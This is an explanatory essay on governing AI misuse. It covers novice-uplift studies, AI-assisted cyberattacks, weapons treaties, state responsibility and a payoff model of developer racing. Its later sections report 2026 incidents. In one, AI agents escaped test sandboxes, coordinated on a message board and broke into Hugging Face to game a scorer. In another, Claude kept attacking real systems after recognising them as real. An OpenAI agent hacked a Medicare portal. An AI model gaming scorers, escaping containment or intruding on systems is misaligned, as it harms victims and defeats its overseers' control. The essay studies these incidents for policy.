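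The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

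The trial did show signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days earlier than the others, of whom 55.3% succeeded. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true multiplier lay between 0.74 and 2.62. Because a multiplier below 1 would mean that AI made novices less likely to succeed, the results are consistent with anything from mild harm to a large benefit.

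The trial had too few successes to rule out an effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was far harder than they expected. This left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. Amodei reported a doubling or tripling of success in Anthropic's own tests. The trial's interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic was measuring different things.

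Some features of the trial make it a poor guide to a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly, which would have made the work harder. They could also attempt the tasks separately, without joining them into one process. But they had only eight weeks, and many used the AI clumsily. A patient group with more practice might have gained more from the AI.

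The participants' experience fits what Danzig learned from Aum. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful laboratory work looks like. During the trial, those with AI lost some confidence in the models, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

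Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and could not use AI, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well the novices did. The study was also small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 doing the longer programming tasks. Still, the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is what we would expect if AI supplies knowledge more easily than manual skill.

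Both studies used 2025 models, so neither measures what a 2026 model can do. In the laboratory trial the AI often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Better answers would prevent some of the failures in the trial, but not those caused by participants' lack of practice at laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its 2025 models had clearly been too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. This is a developer's statement of uncertainty about its own products, and it shows only that the 2025 evidence is out of date.

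### Who has used AI to attack?

Computer attacks need no laboratory, and AI has been used in real attacks as well as in experiments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

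In the best-known early case of an AI-run attack, the attackers were a group working for a state, not a lone individual. They misused a private company's product, and the company, rather than the victims' governments, found the misuse and closed the accounts. The AI often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so its operators had to check its claims.

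Anthropic argued that less experienced and less wealthy groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. In its 2026 report, it claims that this has happened and that it found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. The report describes Russian state-linked espionage against more than 20 organisations, as well as criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment. These criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic's earlier report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Anthropic also reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users were set apart by how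 well they organised the AI's work, and no longer by technical skill.

The evidence that AI has made private groups more capable is weaker for physical weapons. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a rocket, but the test seems to have failed. A team in Russia worked on software for a drone swarm that could choose human targets. The team claimed to have government funding, but Anthropic could not confirm this and thinks they were freelancers. Both groups already had expertise and hardware, so these cases are better evidence that AI saves capable people time than that it turns novices into weapons makers.

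The same report describes five biological cases in which researchers asked Claude for help with work that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim any of the researchers intended harm. Several worked on state-supported projects, and one project was to be carried out at a military research institute. When Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

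Anthropic's reports describe its own customers, and outsiders cannot check most of what they say. Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusual, and it cannot see what people do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers. It would also see little of what a government did with its own AI. The reports show that both states and criminals use commercial AI in attacks, but they cannot show which does so more. They mainly record thefts of secrets and money, which are hard to compare with the deaths caused by older technologies.

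### Why a short record is a weak guide

No private group has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon in the 30 years since Aum's attack on Tokyo. That sounds reassuring, but a simple calculation shows how little it rules out. Assume again that attacks happen independently, now at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then:

P(no attack) = e^(−rT)

If attacks happened once a decade on average, the chance of 30 years without one would be only about 5%, so the record is good evidence against a rate that high. The chance would be about 74% at one attack a century and about 99.7% at one every 10,000 years. Thirty years without an attack would be unsurprising at either of these lower rates, although one is a hundred times the other.

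The calculation also assumes a constant rate of attacks. If AI changes what a malicious user can do, we can estimate the new rate only from the years after the change, and there have been very few of them. Even if attacks now averaged one a year, there would be a 37% chance of no attack in the first year.

The same caution applies to the history of states. On 5 August 1945 no one had died in a nuclear attack, and within four days two cities were in ruins. Eighty years without another nuclear attack is too short a period to show that nuclear war is very unlikely.

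The reasons for past failures are more useful than the number of past attacks, because we can ask which of those reasons AI would remove. Aum made mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, but it also lacked hands-on skill, and the 2025 trial suggests that advice alone is a poor substitute for it. Ivins was an insider, and if the FBI was right about him, AI would have given him almost no help and only his employer's controls could have stopped him.

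## How do agreements between states reach private actors?

A treaty against chemical weapons binds only the governments that join it. Each government must then pass and enforce a national law that applies to private actors, such as companies and religious sects. The weapons treaties use this method mainly against malicious users and insiders. It is harder to apply to frontier AI developers, because a developer may mean no harm and still sell a product that causes harm in another country.

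The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out the method most fully. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each government to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids governments to do, with criminal penalties for violations. The law must also apply to the country's citizens abroad. A Belgian chemist who made nerve gas in a garage in Brazil would therefore break both Brazilian and Belgian law, and the two governments would have to help each other with the case.

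When Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground in March 1995, the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin. Its parliament passed one the following month. Such a law allows the police to act against people making the gas before they use it.

The method can fail at every stage. A government may never join the treaty, may join but pass no law, or may pass a law that its police do not enforce.

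### Counting plutonium and inspecting factories

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970. Its nuclear-armed members promised not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, which covers terrorists as well as governments. The other members promised not to acquire them and agreed to safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Safeguards are largely a matter of bookkeeping. Each government keeps accounts of the nuclear material in its country, including material in privately owned plants, and IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. The basic sum is:

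Expected stock = Opening stock + Receipts − Shipments

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.6 kg, they have to decide whether the 0.4 kg difference is a measuring error or whether someone has taken some plutonium. Cameras and seals help them decide by showing whether anyone opened a store between visits.

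Safeguards are meant to catch governments that divert their own material to weapons. Each government, not the inspectors, is responsible for guarding that material against thieves. Zheng Lefeng, in the Brookings collection, therefore gives the treaty only part of the credit for keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. He also credits export controls, separate conventions on nuclear security, and an agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

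Nearly every country has joined the main weapons treaties. VERTIC (2025), a London organisation that studies treaty verification, counted 190 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 189 to the Biological Weapons Convention and 193 to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear treaty, and A.Q. Khan's network combined Pakistani knowledge with parts from companies in member states with weak export laws. Trager also notes that scholars disagree about whether the treaty has done more harm than good. Critics argue that its offer of civilian nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

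The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches further into private business, because companies make most of the world's chemicals. For example, a company that produces an ingredient of ballpoint ink that could also be used to make mustard gas tells its government how much it made. The government passes the figure to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can send inspectors to the factory. In its checklist for legislators, the OPCW asks governments to make this reporting compulsory for people and companies. Plants that make many ordinary organic chemicals also face reporting and inspection, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Information About the Convention*.

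The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* lists the deadlines for these reports. Governments must file figures for the past year within 90 days of its end. Forecasts for the coming year are due at least 90 days before it starts for the most tightly controlled chemicals, and at least 60 days before for the rest. Not every government meets these deadlines. According to the OPCW (2026), 66 states with something to declare filed their 2025 figures on time, compared with 69 the year before.

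A sect like Aum would never file a declaration. Inspections affect it indirectly, by making honest companies keep track of what they sell and to whom. The OPCW (2026) has addressed terrorism more directly since 2017, when its Executive Council adopted a decision on the use of chemical weapons by non-state actors. Its head reports to the council on that work every year.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also requires governments to prevent private people from making biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Trager argues that governments thought chemical weapons were more useful on the battlefield, so they cared more about catching cheats on the chemical weapons ban. Biology is also hard to inspect, because the convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a tank of bacteria is legal depends on its owner's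 purpose.

Negotiations on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, records two modest steps since then. A small, mostly administrative support unit was created after a review conference in 2006, and in 2022 members agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention. As a result, no outside body routinely checks whether a government enforces its biological weapons law against private actors.

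Trager argues that a ban is useful even when states break it. Only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists cannot admit to working on them. That stigma probably deters some researchers, but the Soviet programme got around it by not telling most of its staff what their work was for.

### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* placed duties on every UN member, including those outside the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A Chatham House briefing explains that the Council could do this because it declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace, which allowed it to make binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

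The resolution gives governments three main duties. They must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, moving or using these weapons, or from helping or financing someone who does. They must also control related materials by accounting for and guarding them, policing borders and checking exports.

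Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The test depends on lawful authority, not motive, so it covers an insider who attacks without orders but not a private company that makes a vaccine for the army under contract. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that the resolution does not rely on a definition of a terrorist, which helps because UN members have never agreed on one.

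Some governments disliked that the Council's fifteen members were making law for the whole world, and that the five permanent members all had nuclear weapons. The resolution did not change existing rights and obligations under the treaties, so those five gave up nothing they had. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* reports that the resolution was not easy to adopt and that the Council held an open debate six days before the vote.

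The Council also created a committee to track what governments did. By November 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 185 countries had reported to it and eight never had. But a report can list measures that a government only plans to take, so the figure overstates how many countries have working controls. Only 39 countries had submitted the voluntary action plan that the committee encourages.

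Export laws are a better measure. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that only six of the eleven countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had national export control laws. That was 22 years after the Council ordered every government to control exports of these materials.

The committee has little power to speed things up. It mostly matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, and in 2025 it received only five new requests, although 46 governments were offering help. It published its first guide to export controls that year. In March 2026 the committee had no chair for the year, so the United States, as Council president that month, gave the committee's annual briefing. Members asked for vacancies in the committee's group of experts to be filled promptly. At a United Nations meeting in August 2025, South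 Korea asked whether the template the committee uses to track national laws, last revised in 2017, had kept up with technology.

Private companies sometimes cover gaps that governments leave. UNODA describes how the delivery company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, checks shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. A carrier that applies the same checks everywhere can stop a dangerous package in a country with no export law. But a list of names will not catch a buyer who sets up a new company with a clean record. DHL also supplied this account of how well its own system works.

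### Space companies and the governments behind them

Article VI of the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually known as the Outer Space Treaty, makes each government internationally responsible for its country's activities in space, whether a public agency or a private company carries them out. The government must also authorise and continually supervise private activities.

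Article VII also makes states liable for damage. If a rocket takes off from New Zealand and its wreckage destroys a house in Chile, New Zealand is liable even if an American company built and launched the rocket. A 1972 convention later removed the need to prove fault for damage on the ground.

Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. Governments could accept responsibility for private launches partly because there were hardly any, and because nobody can launch a rocket in secret. A large private space industry has since grown under the rule, which is some evidence that strict duties on governments can coexist with commercial development.

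### When is a government responsible for what a company does?

States are not usually responsible for private conduct, except under special regimes like the one for space. The general rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of them as binding custom.

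A state is responsible for an act that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of its officials count, even when they use their positions to do something their superiors have forbidden. A company's acts count when it is using government powers that the law has given it, as a private prison operator does when it detains people. They also count if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government later adopts the act as its own.

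A state's control over a private group is difficult to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for all of the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that the United States had controlled the particular operations involved. By the same reasoning, a government that funds an AI company or buys its products does not become responsible for everything the company does.

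A weaker duty, called due diligence, applies even when the act is entirely private. A government must take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other countries. If it doesn't, it is responsible for that failure, not for the private act.

In an early case, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms and forests across the border in the United States. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of more than 40 British sailors, killed by mines in the Corfu Channel. The court did not determine who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known they were in its waters and had failed to warn ships.

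Due diligence is a duty to make a reasonable effort, so a government that tried and failed may have met it. The duty also depends on what the government knew or should have known. Whether it is binding for computer attacks is disputed. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. Britain said in 2021 that it did not yet see enough state practice to establish a specific binding rule.

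### A worked example

Suppose a company in Canada runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to compare the prices of medical supplies. The Canadian government doesn't know the agent exists. When a hospital in Kenya blocks the agent from its website, the agent breaks into the hospital's network to get the prices. It accidentally shuts down the blood bank's records, and two patients die.

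The weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 don't apply, because nobody made a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The space treaty doesn't apply either. The 2001 Articles don't make the break-in Canada's act, because the company had no government powers and wasn't acting on the government's instructions. Due diligence is the only ground left for holding Canada responsible, and whether Canada is responsible on that ground depends on the facts.

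| Facts | Is the break-in Canada's own act? | Has Canada breached due diligence? |
|---|---|---|
| The government knew nothing and had no reason to | No | Probably not |
| The company had told Canadian police about two earlier break-ins | No | Possibly, if the police could have acted |
| Kenya warns Canada, which does nothing for a week while more hospitals lose their records | No | Probably, for the harm after the warning |
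| A Canadian minister ordered the break-in | Yes | No need to decide, because the act is Canada's own |

The company could face consequences even if Canada does not. The patients' families could sue it, and Kenya could prosecute those responsible under its own computer crime laws, although it would need Canada's help to reach a company with no staff or property in Kenya.

These rules give governments a reason not to ask AI developers about dangerous incidents, since governments that don't know of an incident can more easily plead ignorance. International courts have partly closed this loophole. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires states to adopt suitable rules and to exercise some vigilance over private operators. A government that knows an industry is dangerous but doesn't supervise it at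 all might therefore breach the duty without knowing of any particular incident. No court has decided how much supervision of AI the duty would require.

Under a rule like the one for space, Canada would have had to authorise the company's activity and keep supervising it. A version of Article VII would also require Canada to compensate Kenya, even if it had known nothing about the activity. Canada would then have a strong reason to find out what its AI companies were doing. But a government cannot license every price-comparison agent the way it licenses a rocket launch. Such a rule could more plausibly cover the training of frontier models, because few organisations do it and they need very large data centres.

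### What carries over to AI?

Nuclear accounting can reveal a theft because the stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Inspectors could instead count the specialised chips used to train models. *The AI power paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, suggests applying arms control methods to chips and data centres. They concede that this approach is limited because a trained model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train. Counting chips could therefore help governments supervise frontier developers, but it would do little to stop a malicious user who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

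History also gives reason to doubt that states will make a binding agreement on advanced AI. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, finds that governments have sometimes made binding treaties about physical technologies, such as aircraft and nuclear weapons, but at best informal arrangements about information technologies, such as the internet and radio. She expects artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most mental work, to follow the pattern of information technologies, because its harms are less visible and governments do not want to give up an advantage.

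Her contrast is too sharp. International radio regulations bind the governments that accept them, and the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to make hacking a crime and to hold companies liable in some cases. The convention uses the same method for computer crime that the chemical weapons treaty uses for chemical weapons. Its weakness is that neither Russia nor China has joined.

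Dumbacher's examples suggest that governments are more willing to restrain private people than themselves. They have agreed to punish hackers but have no treaty that bans cyberattacks by states. Resolution 1540 likewise imposed new duties about terrorists without limiting the permanent members' own arsenals. Trager argues more generally that arms control does not usually happen when it would limit the powerful. By the end of 2021, after eight years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

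For autonomous weapons, Trager proposes letting a small number of states develop the technology on condition that they help keep it from everyone else, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Those states would then have an interest in enforcing the rules. The same bargain might work for governments that want to keep powerful AI from malicious users. It is less suited to restraining frontier developers, because a government that sees its AI companies as a source of national strength has the same reason not to restrain them as it has not to restrain its army.

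### The United States and China

The governments of the United States and China have the most influence over frontier developers. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes three ways for them to cooperate against malicious users.

He would have both countries adopt common guidelines on what AI models may do in cyber, chemical and biological work, so that an attacker refused by an American model could not turn to a Chinese one. They would also share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including examples of their requests. They would set up emergency hotlines because a terrorist group might attack one country and make the attack appear to come from the other, and the two governments would need to work out what had happened before either retaliated.

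Chan's fellow contributors support the aim but doubt how fully it can be achieved. Michael O'Hanlon thinks these measures will work only if the major powers share a purpose and do not use the technology against each other, and he even calls for a settlement between China and Taiwan. He also suggests screening people who want access to advanced DNA synthesis tools. Qi Haotian recommends starting with small, specific steps, such as parallel limits on the chemical and biological answers AI models give, because the two sides can test these without much trust in each other. He warns that rules focused on restriction could hold back poorer countries, which often face AI-enabled crime with little capacity to police it.

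Zheng objects that two countries are not enough. Malicious users can look for the least regulated system anywhere, so he wants American and Chinese agreements to lead to wider ones through the United Nations. He finds modest encouragement in the two countries' direct talks. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantial. But later that year their presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Zheng calls largely symbolic. In 2025, the American and Chinese presidents met in Busan and called for more cooperation on AI.

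Sharing information may be the hardest of Chan's proposals to carry out. Anthropic attributed the best-known AI-run hacking campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, so American officials would be discussing malicious users with a government they suspect of sponsoring some of them. Common guidelines can shape what a developer releases, but a user who has downloaded an open-weight model may be able to remove its safeguards.

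A hotline needs much less trust, and it is where the United States and China have made the most progress. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. The two sides planned their next exchange by November. Such a channel can prevent a misunderstanding after an attack, but it does not by itself oblige either government to control its developers.

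### Should companies sign?

Bremmer and Suleyman want AI developers to attend international summits and sign the resulting agreements alongside governments. They argue that outside China a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them, while governments neither understand nor control the technology, so an agreement that left these companies out would fail. They also want scientists, trade unions and civil society groups to have a voice.

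They also propose a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the body that watches for dangers to the world's financial system. It would work directly with the largest technology companies and could order the removal of an extremely dangerous open-weight model from the internet. Removal would not affect copies people had already downloaded, so the board would have to act within hours.

The main objection is that nobody elected these companies. Governments are supposed to represent their citizens in negotiations, although many do so badly, whereas a company's directors answer mainly to its owners. Companies would also be helping to write rules for themselves, and could use their expertise to steer those rules in their favour. Suleyman was running the AI company Inflection AI when he made the proposal, so he had an interest in the outcome.

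Bremmer and Suleyman accept much of this. They acknowledge that companies lack the legitimacy of a social contract or democracy, and they would not give them the same rights as states. Governments would keep a final veto and would have to guard against companies capturing the process. But a veto doesn't help governments recognize a bad proposal if the companies are the only participants who understand the technology.

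Some older international bodies include companies without treating them like states. At the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, each country sends four delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate has a vote. Employers help write labour treaties, but workers have equal weight and only governments can ratify them. Companies can also join the International Telecommunication Union and contribute to its technical work, but only governments vote on its treaties. Either arrangement would give negotiators AI developers' knowledge without making the developers parties to the agreement.

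A company's signature on an agreement would add less than Bremmer and Suleyman suggest. If a developer broke its promise, only a government with jurisdiction over the company or its data centres could investigate it, fine it or shut down its servers. That government can already pass a law that binds the company, with or without its consent. A signature would be most useful where the government is unwilling to pass such a law, but then nobody could make the company keep its promise.

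## How can a private AI developer be dangerous without meaning harm?

A frontier AI developer can sincerely promise to be careful and still take risks that it would refuse if it had no competitors. A company that releases a better model a few months before its rivals wins customers, investors and staff, and keeps most of the gain. If the model then damages a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river. A factory owner who decides to stop polluting mainly has to pay for a filter, but an AI developer that stops to test its model pays for the tests and also loses business to any rival that doesn't stop.

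### A race that neither firm wants

Suppose, with invented figures, that two AI developers, Alder and Birch, compete for $20 billion in profits. If they work at the same speed, they earn $10 billion each. If one hurries while the other spends longer on safety, the faster firm earns $16 billion and the slower one $4 billion.

Hurrying also makes accidents more likely. Each firm that hurries causes expected harm of $40 billion. Alder and Birch each bear $4 billion of this, whichever of them caused it, because an accident reduces trust in the whole industry and brings new restrictions. The public bears the other $32 billion.

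| Choice | Alder ($bn) | Birch ($bn) | Public ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only Alder hurries | 16 − 4 = 12 | 4 − 4 = 0 | −32 |
| Only Birch hurries | 4 − 4 = 0 | 16 − 4 = 12 | −32 |
| Both hurry | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | −64 |

If Birch is cautious, Alder makes $12 billion by hurrying and $10 billion by being cautious. If Birch hurries, Alder makes $2 billion by hurrying and nothing by being cautious. Whatever Birch does, Alder makes $2 billion more by hurrying, and the same is true for Birch. So they both hurry and make $2 billion each, although they could have made $10 billion each if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

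A firm in this position hurries whenever the business it gains by hurrying is worth more than its own share of the harm it causes. Here the business is worth $6 billion and the firm's share of the harm is $4 billion. Caution would be more profitable if the firm had to bear more than $6 billion of the harm, which is 15% of the total. It would also be more profitable if hurrying gained the firm less than $4 billion, perhaps because it had a long lead or because caution would delay it only briefly.

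The table covers a single decision, but real firms face the same choice repeatedly. A firm that abandons caution first gains $2 billion in that round, then loses $8 billion in every later round if its rival does the same. Two firms that care enough about future profits could therefore stay cautious without any law. But each would have to be able to see what the other was doing, and the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter a firm that could use one burst of speed to gain a lead its rival could never close.

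### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

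The new condition fits the formula closely. A firm with a long lead can pause for a while and still be ahead when it resumes, so g is small, while a firm level with its rivals would lose much more. Competition may not have caused the change, since a company that had lost interest in pausing could give the same reason. Either way, Anthropic could rewrite the promise because it had made it to itself.

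### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents on computers that it meant to isolate from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

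The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI's full technical report of 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of these investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

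Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for similar cheating.

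OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, even though the leaders in charge of the response still didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating.

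OpenAI also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI doesn't blame competition for these mistakes. A firm in a hurry might well make them, since keeping a test running and leaving out a monitor both save time, but a warning can also get lost between two teams in an organisation with no rivals.

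### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement of the incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found six in which its model Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest cases dated from April, and three organisations were the main victims. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

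Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic accepts that it could have found the error sooner by checking the connection beforehand or watching the tests as they ran. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. That conclusion suits a company that sells the models, although Anthropic was also arranging for METR to review them.

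In the third case, on 19 June Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

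OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach angered the government most. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. These dates come from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks after OpenAI's email, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

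| Victim | Break-in | Developer knew by | Developer told the victim | Public learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was investigating it. The Australian agency had noticed nothing, and OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell it. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He admitted that waiting was a mistake, and agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian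 inquiry*). Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a company has little to gain by reporting a break-in that nobody else has noticed.

American law did not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in September. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe.

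### Investigators who need an invitation

Outsiders know about most of these failures because the companies chose to publish them. OpenAI decided which dates Wijk and colleagues could investigate, allowed them six days in total in its offices, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments.

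The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note saying so. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. An accident investigator who needed the airline's permission to see the wreckage would have the same problem.

Fortune (2026) reported criticism that the investigation had excluded the agents' earlier attempts to escape. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and accepts that a full one could take weeks or months. In October, METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified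 this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

### When firms did stop

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, although neither firm in the payoff table ever slows down. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and said in August that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

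OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, but The Straits Times dates the announcement to 23 October.

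Each of these pauses came soon after an incident. An incident raises h, because customers, regulators and victims know whom to blame. The pauses were also short, which kept g low. The formula can therefore explain them without assuming that anyone acted from conscience, although the people who ordered them may well have worried about safety too.

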